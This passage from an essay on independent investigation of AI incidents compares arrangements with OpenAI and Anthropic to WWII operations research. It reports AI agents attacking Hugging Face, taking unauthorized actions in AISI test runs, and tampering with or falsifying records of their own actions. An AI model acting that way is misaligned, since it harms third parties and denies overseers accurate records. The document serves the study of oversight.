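The rules on publication varied widely within six months. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. In August, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, but the investigators could tell readers whether anything important was missing. Their private report included more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

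Anthropic's terms are looser. Infobae writes that the company cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic has three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level can publish without it, and the highest level, which only METR has reached, adds access like an employee's.

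Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a similar rule in August would have kept most of the investigators' findings from the public. Transluce is assessing OpenAI's testing rather than investigating an incident, but if it found something alarming in an internal model, it could report the finding only privately.

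The Panel's groups also had to keep their results secret, much of their work for years, but the officers who needed an answer usually received it. Evaluators of AI companies write partly for people outside the company, including governments and the public, so secrecy keeps their findings from part of their intended audience.

### A client that is also the subject

When the Navy asked how to aim torpedoes, the mathematicians studied Japanese ships, and an accurate answer could only help the Navy. In an incident investigation, the company asks about its own conduct and supplies the evidence, and often some of the resources. OpenAI had good reason to find out why its agents had misbehaved, but it also had an interest in what the public heard. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general cited the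 Hugging Face incident. A company that lets outsiders investigate may now help produce evidence against itself.

The contrast with the war is weaker for operations analysts, who could check crews' claims because they worked for the commanders above the crews. A company's board might play the commanders' part. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can bring it disputes over access. The arrangement will be useful only if the committee is willing to disagree with the company's managers.

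Because OSRD funded the groups, a service that disliked an answer could not end a group's contract by itself. The service could still ignore the answer, as the Army Air Forces did with Princeton's part in the B-29 project. The groups also depended on Weaver, whose Panel did end Neyman's contract. They relied on one funder instead of many clients, but that funder was not the subject of their studies.

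METR can refuse a company's money, but it still needs the company's cooperation for future work. The investigators wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, that they knew their report might discourage others from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced what they drafted and redacted. They stood by their conclusions, and there is no evidence that they are wrong. But readers cannot tell how the report would have differed if METR had not needed future cooperation.

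People who worked for the Panel had less reason than organizations like METR to worry about being invited back, because most of them expected to return to university jobs after the war. METR and similar organizations exist to do this work, which has no expected end, and they need funding every year. No event like the end of the war will lead to the release of the records they have seen.

The Panel's clients also kept secrets from the same enemies, Germany and Japan, so the Panel could offer the Navy a method it had developed for the Army. AI companies, however, keep secrets partly from each other. METR now has people at Anthropic and agreements with OpenAI, so it may learn something at one company that would make the other safer but be unable to share it.

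### Is dependence the price of speed?

One reply to these criticisms is that a unit has to accept the company's terms to start quickly. METR and Redwood reached an agreement and were at work that evening, while OpenAI was still investigating. An inquiry with legal powers might have spent those weeks arguing about its right to see the transcripts. Harsher terms could also have led OpenAI to refuse, leaving only its own account.

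Later events partly support this. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, answered many of their questions and sped up their access to its models. The investigators thought this had set an excellent precedent for outside inquiries into AI misbehavior.

The same sequence shows that the quality of the findings depended on OpenAI's continued goodwill. The later visits led the investigators to expand and revise their findings substantially. If OpenAI had ended access after the two planned days, the investigators would have had to publish a report based on far fewer transcripts, which the company had selected. A company embarrassed by an investigation might allow less access.

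The argument is also strongest for terms negotiated during an emergency, but companies and evaluators can agree on access, redactions and funding beforehand, as Anthropic and METR did in October. Under the OSRD's standing contracts, a group could start quickly without letting the client set the terms. The evaluators lack the OSRD's authority as a government agency, so a company can still end a voluntary agreement that it finds too burdensome.

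### Practices that could carry over

The most useful feature to copy would be a standing contract with a funder other than the AI companies, such as a government, a foundation or an industry fund that no company controls. Its terms could resemble the OSRD's, covering costs but not profit and letting the evaluators choose their methods.

The main drawback would be idle time. Suppose serious incidents happen at random about once a month and each occupies a team for a month (both numbers are invented). A single team would wait a month on average for each incident and then work on it for a month, so it would be busy when half of the new incidents arrived. The standard formula for telephone exchanges, which assumes that calls are lost when every line is busy, gives the following results for more teams.

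| Teams | Incidents that find every team busy | Time each team spends on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 31% |

A funder who wanted an answer to nearly every incident would therefore have to pay three teams that spent more than two-thirds of their time on other work. Like the Columbia group in its quiet weeks, a safety unit could use that time for work of lasting value, such as improving its tools and testing old conclusions. Relying on too few organizations is also a risk. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, agreed to examine Anthropic's, planned to review AISI's and is now working with both companies.

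A screening committee could decide which incidents most needed an outside team and which questions the team should ask. Publishing the questions that companies refused would be especially useful, since the lack of such a list makes the Panel's record hard to judge. Unlike Weaver's committee, the screening committee should probably include someone who speaks for the people affected.

Independent members would be hard to find. Accenture has business with Anthropic, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. Anthropic is also in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked. Weekly meetings would add delay, and the committee could not force a company to let anyone in.

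A unit would also need people like Rees who know which records a company keeps and which people understand them. They would have to stay with the same company across several assessments, because someone who arrives during an emergency must rely on whatever the company offers. They might come to share the company's point of view, though, and they would learn secrets that made it hard to move to a competitor. Employees would also need to be able to talk to them without fear of dismissal, a protection only the companies or the law can provide.

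The Columbia group's habit of replacing unknown quantities with agreed ranges would take little effort to adopt, and some investigators already come close to it. AISI cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, but it can go ahead with its plans to restrict internet access and watch evaluations as they run, because these make sense whatever the agents believed.

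The ranges also show which uncertainties matter. Wijk and colleagues estimate that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, while looser criteria gave about 50 percent. Either figure justifies some safeguard against tampering, but a company deciding how many suspicious transcripts its staff could review would need to know which figure to plan for.

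Repeated runs of the same test can make a result look more precise than it is. In AISI's exercise, agents took unauthorized action in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 11 and 35 percent. But some agents used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent, just as bombs dropped in a row share the same aiming error. The real uncertainty is wider than that range, and the rate may be quite different in another kind of test.

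The method has a more serious limit in AI work. Nobody was trying to hide a bomber's vulnerability from the statisticians at Columbia, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found small, obvious attempts in about 7 percent of the transcripts and warned that they could have missed more skillful ones. A range based on what investigators detected may therefore not include the true value.

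Finally, a unit could reserve some of its time for problems that belong to nobody, as Edwin Paxson wanted the Panel to do. AISI's incident came from such a problem. AISI had once judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable, but did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. No outside body had a particular reason to ask about the decision, and a small team could probably have checked it in a few days.

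Reserving one day in five for this work would slow every planned assessment, and companies that had arranged to host an evaluator for six weeks might object. The quick answers would also need follow-up, which the Panel's bombing researchers rarely had time for, so a unit should decide in advance which answers it will recheck.
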